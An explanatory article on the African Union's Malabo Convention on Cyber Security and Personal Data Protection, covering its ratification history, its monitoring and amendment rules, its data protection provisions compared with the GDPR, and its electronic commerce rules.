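# The Malabo Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection

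## What the Convention is and which states it binds

The African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, or Malabo Convention, is a treaty of the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states. The AU's Assembly of heads of state and government adopted it on 27 June 2014 in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, and it entered into force on 8 June 2023. It is not the Malabo Protocol, a treaty on the African Court of Justice and Human Rights that the Assembly adopted on the same day.

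The text the African Union (2014) adopted has 38 articles and covers three subjects. After the definitions in Article 1, Articles 2 to 7 deal with electronic transactions, namely online commerce, electronic contracts and electronic signatures. Articles 8 to 23 protect personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Articles 24 to 31 cover cybersecurity and cybercrime. The last seven articles set out who may join the treaty, who monitors it and how states can change it.

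### From Johannesburg to Malabo

The preamble traces the Convention to the Oliver Tambo Declaration, which African ministers for information and communication technologies adopted in Johannesburg on 5 November 2009. The AU Assembly discussed the same subject at its Addis Ababa summit three months later. By January 2011 the AU Commission, the Union's secretariat, had issued a draft jointly with the UN Economic Commission for Africa. The draft aimed to harmonise national laws on electronic commerce, data protection, cybersecurity and cybercrime, according to its opening summary (African Union, 2011). So the plan was to cover all four subjects in one treaty from the start of the drafting, and two declarations on harmonising cyber legislation, made in Abidjan and Addis Ababa in 2012, did not change it.

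The draft's title referred to a "Credible Legal Framework for Cyber Security in Africa" and did not mention personal data. By 2014, after much criticism, the title included data protection. A timeline by Diplo (2024), a foundation that trains diplomats, lists an online petition against the draft in 2013. According to the newspaper The Zimbabwean, civil society groups and others had objected mainly to the draft's weak protection of privacy. The newspaper described the adopted version as an improvement, partly because it ties national cyber laws to constitutional rights and to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights.

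### Signing, joining and being bound

A state's signature formally shows support for the treaty but does not yet bind the state to its rules, although general treaty law expects a signatory not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. SOAWR's *Protocol Watch*, a guide to another AU treaty, defines ratification as the formal act by which a state consents, at the international level, to be bound by a treaty it has signed. Accession has the same effect for a state that never signed. Under Article 35, any AU member may ratify or accede by following its own constitutional procedures and then depositing a document (the "instrument") with the Chairperson of the AU Commission. An AU member that has done either is a State Party. The rules begin to bind the State Parties when the Convention enters into force, which Article 36 sets at thirty days after the Chairperson receives the fifteenth instrument.

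Signing the Convention is not enough to bind a state, which must also ratify it or else accede to it. Nigeria signed on 23 January 2024 but had not ratified by 8 July that year, the date of the African Union's (2024) status list. Fifteen months later, Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) still counted it among the states yet to ratify. Nigeria therefore has no duty to bring its laws into line with the Convention. Mauritius never signed but acceded in March 2018, and since June 2023 it has been bound by the whole Convention in its dealings with the other State Parties.

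The Convention does not regulate companies directly, even in a state party such as Mauritius. Most of its criminal provisions begin "State Parties shall take the necessary legislative and/or regulatory measures". CIPIT's *The African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection*, an overview from Strathmore University in Kenya, describes the whole Convention as a framework for compatible national legislation. A bank in Port Louis must therefore follow Mauritian law, and if that law falls short of the Convention, the state is in breach rather than the bank.

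The Convention's legal effect is harder to determine in countries whose constitutions make treaties part of domestic law. Kandolo (2025), in *La ratification par la RDC de la Convention de Malabo*, argues that the Convention mainly obliges states to create the conditions for data protection and does not aim to give citizens rights they can invoke directly. But the paper also argues that the Convention's provisions apply directly in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DR Congo), because Article 215 of the Congolese constitution ranks published treaties above ordinary laws, provided the other party also applies them. These two positions are only partly compatible. An article that tells a state to pass a law gives a judge almost nothing to apply. However, some of the data protection articles state what a data controller (the person or body that decides to collect and process personal data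 and determines the purposes) must do, and a judge could in principle apply those without a statute.

### The ratification record

Senegal made the first deposit more than two years after the Convention was adopted, and the Convention became binding nearly seven years after that. The dates below come from the African Union's list of 8 July 2024.

| State Party | Signed | Ratified or acceded | Deposited |
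| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senegal | – | 3 Aug 2016 | 16 Aug 2016 |
| Mauritius | – | 6 Mar 2018 | 14 Mar 2018 |
| Guinea | – | 31 Jul 2018 | 16 Oct 2018 |
| Namibia | – | 25 Jan 2019 | 1 Feb 2019 |
| Ghana | 4 Jul 2017 | 13 May 2019 | 3 Jun 2019 |
| Rwanda | 16 Apr 2019 | 14 Nov 2019 | 21 Nov 2019 |
| Mozambique | 29 Jun 2018 | 2 Dec 2019 | 21 Jan 2020 |
| Angola | – | 21 Feb 2020 | 11 May 2020 |
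| Congo (Republic) | 12 Jun 2015 | 24 Sep 2020 | 23 Oct 2020 |
| Zambia | 29 Jan 2016 | 15 Dec 2020 | 24 Mar 2021 |
| Togo | 2 Apr 2019 | 30 Sep 2021 | 19 Oct 2021 |
| Cape Verde | – | 13 Nov 2020 | 5 Feb 2022 |
| Niger | – | 22 Feb 2022 | 16 Mar 2022 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | – | 8 Mar 2023 | 3 Apr 2023 |
| Mauritania | 26 Feb 2015 | 19 Apr 2023 | 9 May 2023 |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | 29 Jan 2016 | 25 Sep 2023 | 15 Feb 2024 |

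The Convention entered into force thirty days after Mauritania deposited the fifteenth instrument on 9 May 2023. Article 36 requires fifteen instruments "of ratification", but the AU also counted accessions, which made up eight of the first fifteen. By July 2024, the Convention had sixteen State Parties, half of which had never signed it. Twenty-one states had signed, but thirteen of them had not become parties, including South Africa, Tunisia and Benin, which was the first state to sign, in January 2015. Another 26 states had neither signed nor become parties, including Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya and Morocco.

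The number of State Parties at the end of 2026 is uncertain. Kandolo reports that DR Congo deposited its instrument on 27 June 2025 and calls it the nineteenth state, without naming the seventeenth or eighteenth. Four months later, Chatham House wrote that less than a third of African countries had ratified, which means at most 18 of the AU's 55 members. Youth Democracy Cohort gives 20 for 2026. The treaty table in the African Union's *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters* can't resolve the difference. Although it has entries from as late as June 2026, its row for the Convention dates from May 2020 and still lacks a date of entry into force.

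Part of the confusion comes from counting domestic approval as deposit. In DR Congo, for example, ministers adopted a ratification bill on 6 December 2022, according to Data Protection Africa's *Democratic Republic of Congo*, and the National Assembly gave approval in April 2023, more than two years before the reported deposit. In between, *Madagascar Joins the Malabo Convention on Cyber Security* (Quenum, 2024) listed DR Congo, Benin and Madagascar as having ratified. The AU's list, dated six days later, shows no deposit from any of them.

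Madagascar is plausibly one of the missing names. Its National Assembly and Senate authorised ratification on 21 June 2024 in *Loi n° 2024-004*, and the constitutional court cleared the law on 10 July. But DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Madagascar*, an undated guide written no earlier than the end of 2024, describes publication in the official gazette as still pending. Sixteen State Parties are therefore certain, and DR Congo is very probably a seventeenth. The figure of 20 may be right, but a newer AU list is needed to confirm it.

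The Convention does not yet bind Kenya. Kenya's Cabinet approved accession in 2025, and its data protection commissioner consulted ministries, counties, companies, academics and civil society from 18 September to 6 October that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner closes consultation on accession*. Otieno's *Accession to the Malabo Convention and the Future of Data Governance* (2025) called the Cabinet's approval "a decisive move" that would change how Kenya manages data. Under treaty law, the approval was an internal step with no effect on other states. Citizen Digital's *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* reports that the National Assembly must still approve accession. Kenya would then deposit its instrument of accession in Addis Ababa. The Convention's row in Kenya's treaty record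 at AfricanLII is empty, though the latest entry in that record dates from May 2024.

### Why ratification took so long

The Convention took nine years from adoption to entry into force, which is slow but not unheard of in the African Union (AU). By the dates in the AU's treaty table, the Pelindaba Treaty, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, took thirteen years and the African Charter on Statistics took six. The Kampala Convention on internally displaced people took three years, and the agreement on the African Continental Free Trade Area took fourteen months. The comparison is rough because the required number of ratifications varies, but it suggests that AU members can move fast when a treaty matters to them.

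The free trade agreement also weakens the explanation that the Malabo Convention suffered from combining three subjects, because the agreement is broad too and involves far more money. Combining commerce, data protection and criminal law plausibly still did some harm, since they tend to belong to different ministries and an objection to any one chapter holds up the other two.

National legislation probably mattered more. Youth Democracy Cohort points out that many African states have passed their own cybercrime and data protection laws, and a government that already has such laws gains less by joining the Convention. Madagascar adopted much of the Convention's content without being a party. According to its National Assembly, the country's data protection act, promulgated in January 2015, drew on the Convention, and parliament did not authorise ratification for another nine years. However,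 a state whose law already matches the Convention also has the least to change when it joins, which weakens this argument.

Limited capacity is also a real obstacle to carrying out the Convention, but it does not separate the states that joined from those that stayed out. The SADC Parliamentary Forum's *Motion on Strengthening Cybersecurity* (2025), from an assembly of southern African parliaments, puts Africa's shortage of cybersecurity professionals at nearly 100,000. The Council of Europe found that by mid-2016 only 12 of 54 African countries had basic legal provisions on cybercrime and electronic evidence. In the International Telecommunication Union's 2020 cybersecurity index, which Quenum cites, Guinea scored 20.53, Madagascar 23.33 and Mozambique 24.18. Guinea and Mozambique had both joined the Convention by January of that year. Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya, which have much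 larger economies, had not joined by July 2024. Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) identifies the leading member states as the ones delaying, even after cyberattacks on Kenyan government systems and Nigerian election infrastructure in 2023.

Other treaties offered an alternative, at least for cybercrime. Morocco, which returned to the AU only in 2017, acceded the following year to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, as allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) notes. It had not joined the Malabo Convention by July 2024. Other states have pursued both treaties. In August 2016 the Council of Europe named five African states that had joined the Budapest Convention, signed it or been invited to join: Mauritius, Ghana, Morocco, Senegal and South Africa. Three of them are now State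 Parties to the Malabo Convention, including Senegal, the first state to become one. The UN cybercrime convention came too late to explain much of the delay, because EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's cybersecurity treaty enters into force* shows that states were still negotiating it when the Malabo Convention took effect. It may matter more from now on, as Chatham House observes that Algeria and Nigeria led on the UN treaty without having ratified the Malabo Convention.

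Doubts about the text are the hardest explanation to test, because governments seldom say why they have not joined a treaty. The privacy objections raised in 2013 were public and serious. Yet six states, including South Africa and Nigeria, signed between December 2022 and January 2024, when the text was almost a decade old and had not improved. Signing commits a state to little, so this does not prove that they were content with the text. Overall, states seem to have given the Convention low priority rather than refused it.

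### Monitoring, disputes and amendment

A state that joins and then does nothing faces little pressure under the Convention. Article 32 calls for a monitoring mechanism and requires the Chairperson of the Commission to report to the Assembly on setting it up. The mechanism's tasks include gathering information on cybercrime, advising governments, drafting codes of conduct for public officials and reporting regularly to the AU's Executive Council on each State Party's progress. Article 32 sets no deadline for creating the mechanism and no rules on its membership. It also doesn't provide for individual complaints or penalties, although the AU's policy organs may assign the mechanism further tasks. Nearly all the listed tasks concern cybersecurity and cybercrime, and data protection is covered only by general phrases about human rights violations in cyberspace. At the time of the fifteenth deposit,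 Power Law Africa's *African Union* (2023) still listed regional monitoring bodies and a model data protection law among the things to be created.

Under Article 34, State Parties in a dispute must first negotiate directly. If that fails, they are to try other peaceful means, such as good offices (a third party brings the sides together), mediation or conciliation. The article encourages them to use the AU's dispute procedures but does not require them to go before any court. It gives companies and private persons no role. Under Article 38, a State Party can leave the Convention by giving one year's written notice.

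Article 37 makes the Convention slow to amend. Any State Party may propose an amendment to the Chairperson, who has thirty days to pass it on to the others. The Assembly considers it at its next session, on the Executive Council's recommendation, if all State Parties have had at least three months' notice. Under Article 37(5), an amendment adopted by the Assembly enters into force according to the rule in Article 36, thirty days after the fifteenth ratification. With somewhere between 16 and 20 State Parties, nearly all of them would have to ratify a second time. The first fifteen ratifications of the Convention took almost nine years. Article 37 also leaves open whether an amendment in force binds a State Party that has not accepted it.

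### Ratify first or revise first

These rules bear on the main dispute about the Convention's future. One camp wants the remaining states to join the Convention as it stands. In May 2026 Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings, a vice-president of the Pan-African Parliament, called ratification essential to protecting citizens online, GhanaWeb (2026) reported. Kandolo defends the text, arguing that a set of guiding principles should not be called "obsolete" because lawful processing, a stated purpose, limited storage and security apply to any technology, and a later protocol could add what is missing.

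Critics answer that the Convention, adopted in 2014, is out of date. Kandolo quotes two of them, W. F. Dongbou and W. Semmar-Belghazi, who argue that the drafters did not consider artificial intelligence, connected devices or the flow of personal data to powerful companies abroad. Diallo (2024), in *Global Africa*, welcomes the Convention's entry into force but sees implementing and updating it as the next challenges, and wants it continuously revised to cover artificial intelligence and cyberterrorism. This argument supports revising the Convention while carrying it out, and gives governments no reason to delay joining. The stronger reason to wait is that a state joining now must write laws to fit the 2014 text and may have to rewrite them later.

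The Convention has rules, though thin ones, in some areas where critics see gaps. Article 14(5) restricts decisions about people based only on automated processing, although the Convention does not name artificial intelligence. Article 14(6) restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the AU, and Article 30(1)(b) makes the use of digital technology an aggravating circumstance in terrorism.

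The amendment procedure also gives governments a reason to join first. Only State Parties may propose amendments, so a government that stays out because it dislikes the text cannot propose changes, though it keeps its seat in the Assembly that votes on them. More State Parties would also make the second round of fifteen ratifications easier to reach. A government that objects only to particular provisions could instead join with reservations, excluding or modifying those provisions for itself. Article 38 refers to reservations, and nothing in the final provisions forbids them.

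allAfrica carried a different view in October 2026: Africa has enough legal frameworks, and what it lacks is institutions that can work together under pressure. The article's example is Operation Serengeti 2.0, in which police from 18 African countries and the United Kingdom made 1,209 arrests between June and August 2025. The operation is good evidence that cooperation need not wait for every state to ratify. It says less about the data protection chapter, where the work falls to legislatures and regulators rather than to police.

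The African Union's treaty table, which includes instruments the Assembly adopted as recently as February 2025, lists no protocol amending the Convention. The Assembly has instead made new digital rules through a separate treaty, the free trade agreement, to which it adopted a protocol on digital trade in February 2024.

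## The rules on personal data

Articles 8 to 23 of the Convention require each State Party to pass a data protection law and set up an authority to supervise it. These rules follow a European model. Cottier and Greenleaf (2022), in *Data Protection*, trace them back through a 2010 act of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) and Senegal's 2008 law to the French data protection law of 1978 and the EU directive of 1995.

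### Definitions and scope

Under Article 1, data are personal even if they identify someone only indirectly, for example through an identification number or factors specific to the person's physical, economic or social identity. A customer number counts even if the file holds no name. Processing is any operation on such data, by hand or by machine, from collection to erasure. The data subject is the natural person the data are about, so companies have no rights of their own under the chapter. Several bodies can be joint data controllers. A hospital that hires a cloud company to store its records remains the controller because it still determines the purposes of the processing, and the cloud company is a "sub-contractor".

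Consent must be express, unequivocal, free, specific and informed, so silence does not count as agreement. A legal representative can consent for the data subject.

The Convention defines sensitive data as data on religious, philosophical, political and trade-union opinions and activities, sex life, race, health, "social measures", legal proceedings and penal or administrative sanctions. Article 14, which bans the processing of such data, adds ethnic and regional origin, parentage and genetic information but leaves out legal proceedings and sanctions. Neither list names biometric data such as fingerprints.

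Under Article 9, the chapter applies to individuals, companies and the state, and to both paper and computer files. It exempts the temporary copies that networks make when transmitting data, and purely personal or household processing unless the data are for systematic communication to others. The chapter covers processing for public security, defence, research, criminal prosecution or state security, subject to exceptions in other laws.

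The chapter covers processing in the territory of a State Party. Unlike the GDPR, it has no rule extending it to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in that territory or monitor their behaviour there. Article 10(6) calls for a controller established outside the State Parties to name a representative in its filings, but this assumes that the law already applies to the controller. National laws often reach further. *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws* (Raji, Wilder and colleagues, 2025) found that 55 per cent of the 20 laws it examined apply beyond the country's borders.

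### Declaration and authorisation

A controller's first duty is to tell the protection authority what it plans to do. Article 10 sorts processing by the step that must come before it:

| Processing | Step required beforehand |
| --- | --- |
| Household use, private registers, a non-profit body's undisclosed data on its own members | None |
| Common types that are unlikely to harm privacy | Declaration, unless the authority simplifies or waives it |
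| Most other processing | Declaration |
| Genetic information and health research, biometric data, offences and convictions, national identification numbers, linking of files, data of public interest (for example for historical or scientific purposes) | Authorisation |
| Processing for the government or a public service that concerns state security, crime, population surveys or sensitive data | A law or regulation, made after the authority has given its advice |

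The filing must describe the purposes, the data and their origin, the recipients, the storage period, the security measures, any sub-contractor and any planned transfer outside the AU. The authority must decide on a request for authorisation within "a set timeframe". Each state chooses the length of this timeframe, and the authority may extend it. The Convention has no rule for what happens if the authority never answers.

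National practice follows this scheme loosely. Togo, a State Party, requires prior authorisation for large-scale collection of biometric data and for sending data outside ECOWAS, according to allAfrica's *Afrique de l'Ouest* (2026). The biometric rule is narrower than Article 10(4), which applies regardless of scale. The transfer rule is stricter than the Convention's, which covers only transfers to countries outside the AU.

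Article 29(2)(e) requires State Parties to make it an offence to process personal data without completing the preliminary formalities, "even through negligence". A clinic owner who installs a fingerprint reader for staff and forgets to ask for authorisation would commit an offence. The Convention creates no matching offence for a controller who files correctly but then keeps the data for years too long. Article 30(2) exempts the state, local communities and public institutions from the criminal liability of legal persons, although individual officials could still face charges.

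### The six principles and the ban on sensitive data

Article 13 sets six principles for all processing:

1. Processing is legitimate if the data subject consents. The controller can do without consent where the processing is necessary for a legal obligation, a task in the public interest, a contract with the data subject, or the data subject's vital interests or fundamental rights. The list omits the controller's own legitimate interests, a ground that the GDPR allows.
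2. Collection, storage and transmission must be lawful, fair and free of fraud.
3. Controllers must collect data for specific, explicit and legitimate purposes, collect no more than those purposes need, and keep them no longer than necessary. Longer storage is possible only for historical, statistical or research purposes under the law.
4. Data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date.
5. Controllers must disclose information about the data they process.
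6. Processing must be confidential and secure, and a controller that uses a processor must choose one offering sufficient guarantees.

The Convention's third principle limits collection and requires the purpose to be stated in advance, though Cottier and Greenleaf's comparison of international instruments leaves the Convention's column blank for both. Article 16 also requires controllers to disclose the purpose by the time they collect the data.

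For sensitive data, Article 14 starts from a prohibition and then lifts it in ten cases:

- the data subject has manifestly made the data public;
- the data subject has consented in writing;
- processing protects someone's vital interests and the data subject cannot consent;
- a legal claim requires the data;
- a judicial procedure or criminal investigation has begun;
- processing is necessary in the public interest, especially for history, statistics or science;
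- a contract with the data subject requires it;
- a legal or regulatory obligation requires it;
- a public task or official authority requires it;
- a non-profit body with a political, religious, trade-union or similar aim processes data on its members or regular contacts and does not disclose them without consent.

These exceptions remove much of the ban's protection. The exceptions for contract, legal obligation and public task repeat the grounds that already let a controller process ordinary data without consent. An insurer that needs a customer's medical history to perform a contract can therefore rely on the same ground as for a home address. The GDPR has no general contract exception for sensitive data. The Convention's extra requirements for sensitive data are mostly formal. Consent must be in writing, and genetic data also need the authority's permission under Article 10.

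Article 14 also permits processing solely for journalism, research, art or literature if it follows the relevant profession's code of conduct. Article 14(5) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

### Rights of the data subject and duties of the controller

When or before it collects personal data, the controller must tell the data subject who it is, why it wants the data, which categories of data it collects, who may receive the data, how long it will keep the data and whether it plans to send the data abroad (Article 16). It must also tell data subjects that they have the rights of access and correction and can ask to be removed from the file. The article has no separate rule for data that the controller gets from someone else, such as a list bought from a broker.

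Article 17 lets people ask whether a controller processes data about them, and obtain the data, any available information on where the data came from, the purpose of the processing and the recipients. Article 18 lets them object to processing "on legitimate grounds". Before a controller first passes personal data to third parties, or uses the data for third parties' marketing, it must inform the people concerned and let them refuse free of charge. Article 19 lets people demand correction, blocking or erasure of data that are inaccurate, incomplete, unclear or out of date, or whose collection or use is prohibited by law. The Convention sets no deadline for answering any of these requests.

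Data subjects can complain to the protection authority, but the Convention gives them no right to compensation. Some national laws do, and 65 per cent of the laws Raji and colleagues studied let people sue. In Kenya, which has not joined the Convention, the High Court ordered the telecoms company Safaricom to pay 9.9 million shillings for violating the constitutional privacy rights of 11 subscribers, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)*.

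The controller has four continuing duties, three of which restate the principles. Only people acting under the controller's authority and on its instructions may process the data (Article 20). The controller must take appropriate precautions against alteration, destruction and unauthorised access (Article 21), and it may not keep data longer than necessary (Article 22). The fourth duty, which is more unusual, is to keep data usable whatever technical device the controller uses, so that a change of technology does not make old records unreadable (Article 23).

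### The protection authority

Each State Party must establish an independent administrative authority. Its members may not sit in the government, work as business executives or own shares in information technology companies. They take no instructions from anyone and have immunity for opinions they express in their work. The state must give the authority enough staff, equipment and money. These are reasonable safeguards, but they don't cover how members are appointed, how long they serve or who can dismiss them. Article 11(3) leaves the authority's composition to each state.

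The authority receives declarations, grants authorisations, handles complaints, audits data processing and keeps a public directory of it. It can issue a warning or send an official letter telling a controller to stop a breach by a set date. If the controller ignores the letter, the authority can, after hearing both sides, withdraw an authorisation temporarily or permanently, or impose a fine. In an emergency where processing violates fundamental rights, it can stop the processing, block data or prohibit further processing, again only after hearing both sides. All its decisions can be appealed.

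On a literal reading of Article 12(4), a controller pays a fine only for disobeying a letter, so a company that leaks a million records once and then repairs the fault might pay nothing. Article 12(2)(h) gives the authority a general power to impose monetary sanctions, which a national law could use to allow immediate fines. The Convention sets no amounts, whereas the GDPR ties its maximum fines to a company's annual turnover. Tech Hive Advisory reports that the authority in Angola, a State Party, fined a technology company 505,000 US dollars and a digital centre 112,000.

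According to the same newsletter, the government of Niger, a State Party since 2022, approved a decree in May or June 2026 that dissolves its data protection authority and gives the functions to the justice and interior ministries. If the decree works as described, it is very hard to reconcile with the independence rule in Article 11, because a ministry takes instructions from a member of the government. It would also put the interior ministry in charge of supervising police files. The Convention has no penalty for breaching Article 11.

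Elsewhere, the problem is more often a lack of money. At a workshop of French-speaking authorities in Dakar in September 2026, the Senegalese parliamentarian Abdoulaye Tall said the real challenge for these institutions was getting adequate resources. An official of the AU's development agency told the workshop that at least 36 member states had shown interest in technical help with data governance, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026).

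### Transfers abroad

Article 14(6) forbids a controller to send personal data to a state outside the AU unless that state ensures an adequate level of protection for privacy, freedoms and fundamental rights. The Convention does not specify who judges adequacy or by which criteria.

The test depends on whether the receiving country is a member of the AU, regardless of whether it has joined the Convention or has any data protection law. South Sudan, for instance, was still working on a draft bill in mid-2026, according to Tech Hive Advisory. Article 14(6) would let a Zambian insurer send its customer files there without any check, but the insurer would have to show adequate protection before sending them to Brazil, which has had a general data protection law since 2018. The Convention also has no rule on onward transfers. South Sudan was not a State Party in July 2024, and a state outside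 the Convention has no duty under it to stop a company from passing the files on to a third country.

King'ori (2024), in *RECs*, a study of Africa's regional economic communities, lists this among the Convention's shortcomings but also offers the defence that, in 2014, restrictions inside Africa could have hampered efforts to build common transfer practices. That was a fair point when few members had data laws, since a strict test would have blocked transfers to most of them. It is weaker now that most members have such laws, because a test would exclude fewer countries and would give the rest a reason to legislate.

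The drafters had a choice, since regional rules differ on which transfers they restrict. The ECOWAS act, which binds member states, also restricts only transfers that leave the region. The 2012 model law of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), which is voluntary, restricts transfers even to SADC members that have not adopted it, unless specific conditions apply. King'ori finds that states and regional bodies have struggled to enforce any of these restrictions, partly because the texts do not set out the procedures in detail.

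The exception in Article 14(6)(b) is badly worded. It lifts the ban where the controller "shall request authorization" from the national authority before the transfer, which literally means that a request is enough, even if the authority refuses it. The sensible reading is that the controller must obtain permission, because Article 12(2)(k) makes "authorizing trans-border transfer of personal data" one of the authority's tasks, and this would be pointless if a refusal had no effect. Article 12(2)(k) mentions no particular destination, so a state could also rely on it to supervise transfers within Africa, though Article 8(1) protects "the principle of free flow of personal data".

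### Criticisms and the comparison with the GDPR

Cottier and Greenleaf sort data protection standards into three generations, which date from 1981, from 1995 and from the GDPR of 2016. They find the Convention consistent with the first two. The text bears out the commonest complaints about what is missing from the third:

- Breach notification. No article requires a controller to tell the authority or the people affected that data have leaked. The heading "Computerized data breaches" in Article 29 refers to crimes such as interception. Article 29(1)(g) makes vendors disclose weaknesses in their products, which is a different duty.
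- Impact assessment. A controller need not study the risks of its processing in advance. The filing under Article 10 covers some of the same ground, because it must describe the data, recipients and security measures, but it asks for no analysis of harm.
- Portability. Article 17 entitles people to their data but not in a form that another service can read, and Article 23 keeps data usable for the controller's benefit.

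The Convention is two years older than the GDPR, which excuses some of its omissions but not the lack of a duty to report data breaches. California had a notification law by 2003, and the SADC model law included the duty before the Convention was adopted. King'ori correctly adds that the Convention does not define biometric data or profiling. Mauritius and Zambia have borrowed the GDPR's definition of biometric data, while Ghana's act has none.

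The state's freedom to process data for security purposes is a more serious weakness. Other laws can create exceptions to the whole chapter, a government regulation can authorise security files, and the authority only advises on them. The Zimbabwean, a newspaper, objected in 2014 that the Convention does not require judicial oversight, and warned that linking files under Article 15 could increase surveillance. Its example was Zimbabwe's SIM card registration scheme, which created a shared database. The Convention is slightly less permissive than the newspaper suggested, because linking files needs authorisation and Article 15 provides that it "should not" lead to discrimination or limit people's rights. But "should not" is weak compared with the wording of Senegal's law, quoted by Cottier and Greenleaf, which allows linking only if it causes no discrimination or reduction of rights.

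The Convention starts by including national security and police processing, so it compares better with the GDPR here than it first appears. The GDPR does not apply to national security, and the EU regulates police processing in a separate directive. The protection the Convention gives in these areas depends on how far national exceptions go, and the record is poor. In IAPP's *Evaluating African nations' comprehensive privacy laws and their implementation*, Bridget Andere of the digital rights group Access Now names the number of exemptions and the authorities' lack of independence as the two main obstacles to implementing African data protection laws.

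The opposite complaint is that the Convention demands too much paperwork. Cottier and Greenleaf call its system of notification and authorisation "cumbersome (and passé)". The GDPR dropped general notification and relies on controllers to document their own compliance. African national laws tend to keep the older system, and all 20 laws in the study by Raji and colleagues require controllers to register with or notify the authority before processing data.

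Senegal's data protection authority listed 286 declarations, 31 requests for authorisation and 27 authorisations in one quarterly report, according to Tech Hive Advisory. Requests for authorisation increased between July and September 2026, allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026) reports. One quarter does not show how many controllers filed in earlier years, but 286 is a small number for a whole country's businesses and public offices, so many probably never file. If so, making negligent non-filing a crime exposes many people to prosecution for little gain in privacy. Article 10(3) partly remedies this by letting an authority exempt common, harmless processing and spend its time on risky cases. The case for prior authorisation is stronger for biometric databases, where a mistake is hard to undo because people cannot change their fingerprints.

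Defenders can reply that the Convention sets a base on which national law can build. Apart from the general reference to free flow, nothing in Chapter II forbids stricter rules. In 2022 Cottier and Greenleaf listed 17 African countries whose laws required breach notification, including Ghana, Mauritius, Rwanda and Zambia, all State Parties. Mauritius went further in 2026, when its Cabinet approved regulations on data protection officers, a post the Convention does not mention. However, only six of the 16 states that were parties by July 2024 appear on Cottier and Greenleaf's list. The Convention's low base allows better laws but does not ensure that states pass them, and each state that adds its own rules moves a little further from the harmonised law that the preamble calls for.

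### National laws and authorities

Most African countries have data protection laws, whether or not they have joined the Convention. CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026) counted 44 countries with such laws and 37 with working authorities in April 2026. *Businesses face compliance surge as 45 African countries enact data laws* (Akintaro, 2026) reported the company Yellow Card's counts of 45 and 39 in the same month. Cottier and Greenleaf had counted 35 laws in 2022. Even if the Convention now has 20 State Parties, at least 24 countries have a data protection law without being bound by the Convention.

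Some states joined the Convention without passing a data protection law. Mozambique and Namibia had both deposited their instruments of ratification by early 2020, but neither had one of the 35 laws in place in 2022. They were not in breach at that time because the Convention was not yet in force.

Liberia probably legislated outside the Convention. President Joseph Boakai submitted a data protection bill in June 2025, and in August 2026 a minister announced that Boakai had signed it together with a cybercrime act, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). Liberia was not a State Party in July 2024, though it could have joined since, as the 20 parties counted for 2026 are not named. Separately, the ECOWAS act of 2010 already required Liberia, as a member, to have a data protection law. Liberia was one of four members that still had none in 2022. Gambia, another of the four, passed its law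 in September 2025, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (September & October 2025)* (2025).

Kenya passed its Data Protection Act in 2019, and Otieno finds substantial overlap between Kenyan law and the Convention's requirements. In September 2026, Citizen Digital was still reporting calls for Kenya to ratify the Convention. By then, according to Tech Hive Advisory, Kenya had reached the final stages of talks with the EU on having Kenyan data protection recognised as adequate. A positive decision would let personal data flow from the EU to Kenya without further safeguards, which joining the Convention does not do.

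## The rules on electronic commerce, cybersecurity and cybercrime

Like the data protection rules, the Convention's rules on electronic commerce (Articles 2 to 7), cybersecurity (Articles 24 to 28) and cybercrime (Articles 29 to 31) mostly set out which laws states should pass.

### Buying and selling online

States must let people trade online freely, except in gambling, legal representation and the work of notaries. Sellers must give their name, address, email and telephone number, plus their registration number, tax number and licensing authority where these apply. If they post a price, they must be clear about it, including any taxes and delivery charges.

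An advertisement must be recognisable as one and must name the person or company behind it. Direct marketing by email or text message needs the recipient's prior consent, and each message must give an address for opting out. Article 4(4) makes an exception for email, but it lists three conditions without an "and" or "or" to show whether all of them must be met: the seller got the address directly from the recipient, the recipient agreed to contact from marketing partners, and the message concerns similar products from the same seller. If all three must hold, the exception adds almost nothing to the consent rule, but if one is enough, a shop may send marketing emails to anyone who ever gave it an address.

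Article 6 requires states to set the conditions under which an electronic document can meet a legal requirement for a written one. This rule does not cover private deeds on family matters and inheritance. An electronic document carries the same weight as evidence as a paper one if its author is identifiable and its integrity is guaranteed. Under Article 7(4), an electronic signature counts as a handwritten one if it comes from a secure device under the signatory's exclusive control and has a digital certificate attached, so a name typed at the end of an email would not qualify.

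Suppose a teacher in Lusaka orders a solar lamp from a web shop in Accra, and Zambian and Ghanaian law match the Convention. The shop's site shows who runs it and what the lamp costs with delivery. The shop must let her check the order and the price before she confirms, and must then acknowledge the order electronically without unjustified delay. If the courier loses the lamp, the shop is liable to her and can claim against the courier. The shop avoids liability only if it proves that she was at fault or that the cause was force majeure, such as a flood. It must also prove delivery if it claims to have delivered the lamp.

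Article 3 applies the law of the seller's country unless the parties agree otherwise, so a teacher who buys a lamp online from a seller in Ghana would have to rely on Ghanaian law. Articles 2 to 7 give her no right to return a working lamp because she has changed her mind.

### The Digital Trade Protocol

The African Union's Digital Trade Protocol of February 2024, a protocol to the Agreement Establishing the African Continental Free Trade Area, covers many of the same subjects as the Malabo Convention. Both treaties require states to recognise electronic contracts, signatures and invoices, and both regulate marketing messages.

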